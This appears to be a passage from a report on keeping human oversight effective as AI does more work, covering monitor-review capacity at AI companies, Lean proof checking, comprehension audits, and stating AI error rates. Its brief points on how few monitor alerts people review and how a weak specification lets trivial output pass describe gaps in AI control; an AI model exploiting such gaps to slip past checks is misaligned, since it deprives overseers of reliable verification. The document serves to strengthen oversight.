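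Selecting which records people review can also leave them checking very few. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates from Anthropic's published figures that automated monitors covered 50–100 million records of AI activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and that people reviewed about 50 a week. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 alerts from a serious incident would take nearly two years, though a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

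### Let a machine check what it can

For some work, a machine can replace the human check. This acts on both the fourth and fifth links, because the machine doesn't tire and catches every error of the kind it tests for.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of effective checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. A small program at its core checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones. Nobody has to trust the author, so it doesn't matter whether AI makes more mistakes than mathematicians do.

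Such checks let people use work that nobody could supervise by reading. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person roughly 3,500–4,500 years to read.

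Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. For example, Lean's standard library defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, which is convenient but could make a carelessly written statement mean something unexpected. Proofs about software have the same problem. If a sorting program is required only to produce output that is in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Someone must therefore read the statement and its definitions, and check which assumptions the proof uses, which Lean can list. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

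Most office work can't be formally proved correct, but software can check parts of it exactly. It could compare the date of injury in each summary with the date on the claim form, and confirm that the summary mentions every medical report in the file's index. It would miss a report left out of the index, and it couldn't judge whether the summary was fair to a doctor's opinion.

Automated checks also need testing. Gan and Gan point out that a program can still compile when the tool that scans it for faults has failed to analyse it, so work may continue unchecked. They recommend regularly testing the tool on new cases with known answers. An organisation that relies on such tools should also test its staff on finding errors without them. Otherwise it may end up like the simulated organisation whose people caught 21.5% of errors when the checker failed.

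### Test whether people understand what they approve

A signature shows that someone approved the work, but not that they understood it. Testing their understanding addresses the fourth link, since people who don't understand the work are unlikely to notice its errors.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such tests for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. If they failed repeatedly, the team's authority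 to release anything would be suspended.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failure is. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, then

chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give the company a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it needs 90 audits for the same chance. Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, so even 17 audits would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

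Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that reviewers of open-source AI projects pay less attention than they used to. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per line of code fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes. But regular contributors also submitted a median of 183% more code. With that much more code and the same number of comments, comments per line would have fallen by about 65%. So attention per line has probably declined, though reviewers may be putting in as much effort as before.

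Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature. But they cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The audits would need expert auditors with months of access to a company, and few such people are independent of the companies they would audit. Even someone who understands a design and can explain it well may overlook a faulty line.

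STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a simpler test for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. A video takes much less work than an audit, but an author can rehearse it, and viewers can't interrupt with questions. The rules are experimental, and the conference has yet to show whether they keep out papers that their authors don't understand.

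The claims office could do this on a small scale. Once a week, a supervisor could pick a summary the checker had approved and ask her which medical reports support it. Ten minutes would be enough to find out whether she had opened the file.

### Say how often, in what way and how many get through

The cheapest remedy acts on the first two links, by changing what people hear about AI errors. Instead of saying that people make mistakes too, the claims manager could say:

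*The AI gets about 2% of summaries wrong, as staff did. Its most serious error is leaving out medical reports. Our checks catch about 60% of wrong summaries, so about 80 a month get through.*

This keeps the comparison with staff, which is true, but adds the facts people need to decide how much to check. The checker learns what to look for, and the claimant learns how much protection the check provides. The manager also commits to figures an auditor can test. To measure the detection rate, the office would first have to plant errors.

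Researchers have tested parts of such a statement. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust in a model was affected by both the accuracy they were told it had and the accuracy they observed. It also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence in each answer helped people match their trust to its reliability. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Vicente and Matute's warning about an AI's error rate also helped people avoid its errors, as have descriptions of where an AI tends to fail.

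None of these studies tested the whole statement, or compared any part of it with the claim that people make mistakes too. The error rate alone could lead people to check more or less. People who hear that an AI is wrong 20% of the time may become more careful, but those who hear "2%" may feel they can stop checking. Adding the number of errors that get through might counteract that impression, because "80 a month" sounds less reassuring than "2%" even when both describe the same system.

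Who makes the statement may also matter, since the health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study rejected nearly all the wrong advice that came in their department's official voice. A single office could test the wording directly at little cost by giving half its checkers the manager's usual reply and half the fuller statement, then comparing how many planted errors each group caught. With about 80 planted errors in each group, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% against 80%, though that chance would be somewhat lower if only a few checkers did all the work.
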